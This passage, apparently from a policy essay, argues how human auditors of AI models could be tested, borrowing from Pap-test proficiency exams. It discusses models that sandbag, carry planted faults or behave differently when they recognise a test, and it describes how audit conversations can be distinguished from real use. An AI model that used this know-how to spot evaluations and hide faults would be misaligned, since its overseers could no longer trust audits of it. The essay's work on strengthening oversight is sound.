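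A short test can't avoid this, but an employer could add a few planted conversations to the thousands an auditor receives in an ordinary audit, and reveal them before the report is final. Researchers did something similar with mammograms. The employer could then measure whether the auditor finds rare evidence in everyday conditions, without building a complete model for each case.

Unlike a slide, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real use. The conversations scored only 4.6% for realism on average, rising to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real instructions, tools and code. Making a test realistic therefore involves deceiving the model as well as reproducing the auditor's working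 conditions.

### Tools and colleagues

Auditors already work with AI agents, so a test that excluded them would repeat the mistake of testing people on glass slides when they read digital ones at work. Tools can matter as much as skill, though. In one set of models, an AI agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with a tool that generated varied prompts. If candidates used different tools, their scores would not be comparable.

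All candidates should therefore have the same tools, and the testing programme should first run those tools without a human. If the software reports a fault in that run, finding the fault is little evidence of an auditor's judgment. Some cases should also come with a misleading AI summary. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed faults they would otherwise have found. A human auditor might also rely too heavily on a summary, as a pathologist might on a cytotechnologist's answer.

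Teams do much of this work, and a team's score can hide a weak member just as a laboratory's can. Each member could privately record an estimate before the team discusses the case and gives a joint answer. Scoring both the estimates and the joint answer would show how good each person is and whether discussion improves the result. The Pap test can't measure the effect of discussion because it forbids consultation.

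### Cases that leak or go out of date

A Pap slide can be reused in tests for years, but an audit case can't test an auditor who already knows the answer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an open copy of the model from the 2025 challenge, and Taylor's and Sheshadri's teams have both released their models. These releases are good for research and training, but they make the models unsuitable for an exam.

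AuditBench shows how much a leak could help. An agent gets ten guesses for each model and succeeds if any is right. Someone who had memorised the 14 behaviours could guess ten of them without examining the model and succeed 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best tool. There are so few auditors that word about a new case might spread quickly.

Cases also go out of date as models change. The main AuditBench models are built on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and skill at auditing them may not carry over to the most capable models of 2026. A testing programme would have to keep its cases secret and replace many of them every year, which would add considerably to the cost.

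### Scoring without rewarding false alarms

An auditor who flags everything can look competent if the scoring is poor. In the game with two sandbaggers among five models, an auditor who flagged all five would have got two right, as many as the real team got in the end. AuditBench's ten-guess rule has a similar weakness, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty.

Taylor and colleagues penalised false alarms. To win, their auditors had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every harmless model no more than 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation. But an auditor who thinks a model has a 70% chance of being a sandbagger can't win by saying so, because 70% is outside the winning range whether or not the model is a sandbagger.

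The Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, avoids this. The auditor reports a probability q that the model is faulty. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it is faulty and q² if it is not. If the auditor believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q = p, so the auditor does best by reporting the probability they believe.

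If two in five models are faulty, an auditor who gives every model a 95% probability of being faulty gets an average penalty of 0.54. An auditor who gives every model 40% without examining any gets 0.24, so a good auditor must score clearly below that. The programme should keep the share of faulty models secret and vary it, so that candidates can't use it to improve their answers.

A strict pass mark would bring back part of the problem, because an auditor about to fail could improve their chances by gambling on extreme answers. A running average over several years would be safer. Auditors should earn separate credit for naming the fault, with only one or two guesses allowed.

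### A test combined with a review of past audits

These requirements suggest a test in two parts. In the first, the auditor would judge recorded conversations from ten models a year, some with planted faults and some without. Every auditor would see the same recordings, so the cases would be as comparable as digital slides. At 24 minutes per model, this would take four hours a year and give 40 cases in four years.

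In the second part, the auditor would use the standard tools to investigate three live models over the four years, because recordings can't be used to test whether an auditor knows how to provoke a fault. Each investigation would take 32 hours, adding an average of 24 hours a year. Three cases are too few for a reliable score, so they would mainly serve to give the auditor feedback on how they search.

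A review of past audits would then check performance on real work. Auditors would keep every conversation, along with their notes and a log of what they opened. If a fault came to light after a model's release, a second auditor would re-examine the records, mixed with records from other audits so that the known fault didn't stand out. The review could reach one of three conclusions:

- The evidence was in a conversation that the first auditor never opened, which is an error of locating.
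- The first auditor saw the evidence and explained it away, which is an error of interpreting.
- The evidence wasn't in the records, so the audit never provoked the fault. This counts against the auditor only if a competent colleague would have tried something better at the time.

A random sample of apparently clean audits should go through the same review, since some faults may otherwise go unnoticed. Reviewers can question an exact copy of an old model again with newer tools, whereas people who rescreen Pap slides can't take a new sample from a lesion as it was five years ago. Each natural fault found this way could also become a test case, with the tools or setting changed to disguise it.

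The FRONTIER Act would make some of this easier. The largest developers and their assessors would have to keep reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and the government could order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. Developers would also have to preserve the old models and give reviewers access to them.

### The case against certifying individuals

There may be too few auditors to show that a test works. For the Pap proficiency test, the correlation between test scores and performance on the job was 0.24. With 30 auditors, the same correlation would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.55, which is consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. If faults in released models are rarely discovered, the measure of auditors' job performance would be even noisier than it was for Pap tests.

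An audit's success may also depend less on the auditor than on tools, time and the developer's willingness to give access. A certified auditor with poor access could miss a fault that a less skilled auditor with good access would find. The certificate might then do harm by making a weak audit look trustworthy. Licensing organisations rather than individuals deals with more of these conditions, and the FRONTIER Act would also require those organisations to be independent of the AI industry.

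Rules can outlast the methods they were written for. Pap test readers still take an exam designed in 1992, and AI methods change much faster than microscopes do. The UK government warned that certifying audit processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and an official exam for auditors could do the same. A compulsory exam could also drive away some of the few people able to do the work, as CAP believes the Pap proficiency exam did to pathologists in Maryland.

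These are good reasons not to make a licence depend on such a test yet, but they are weaker reasons not to test auditors at all, because one person's reading exposed two of the three saboteurs in the Anthropic experiment. An audit organisation could start by using the test for training, keeping the results confidential and comparing them with the reviews of past audits. A regulator could require the organisation to show that it checks its auditors this way, without setting a pass mark for each person.
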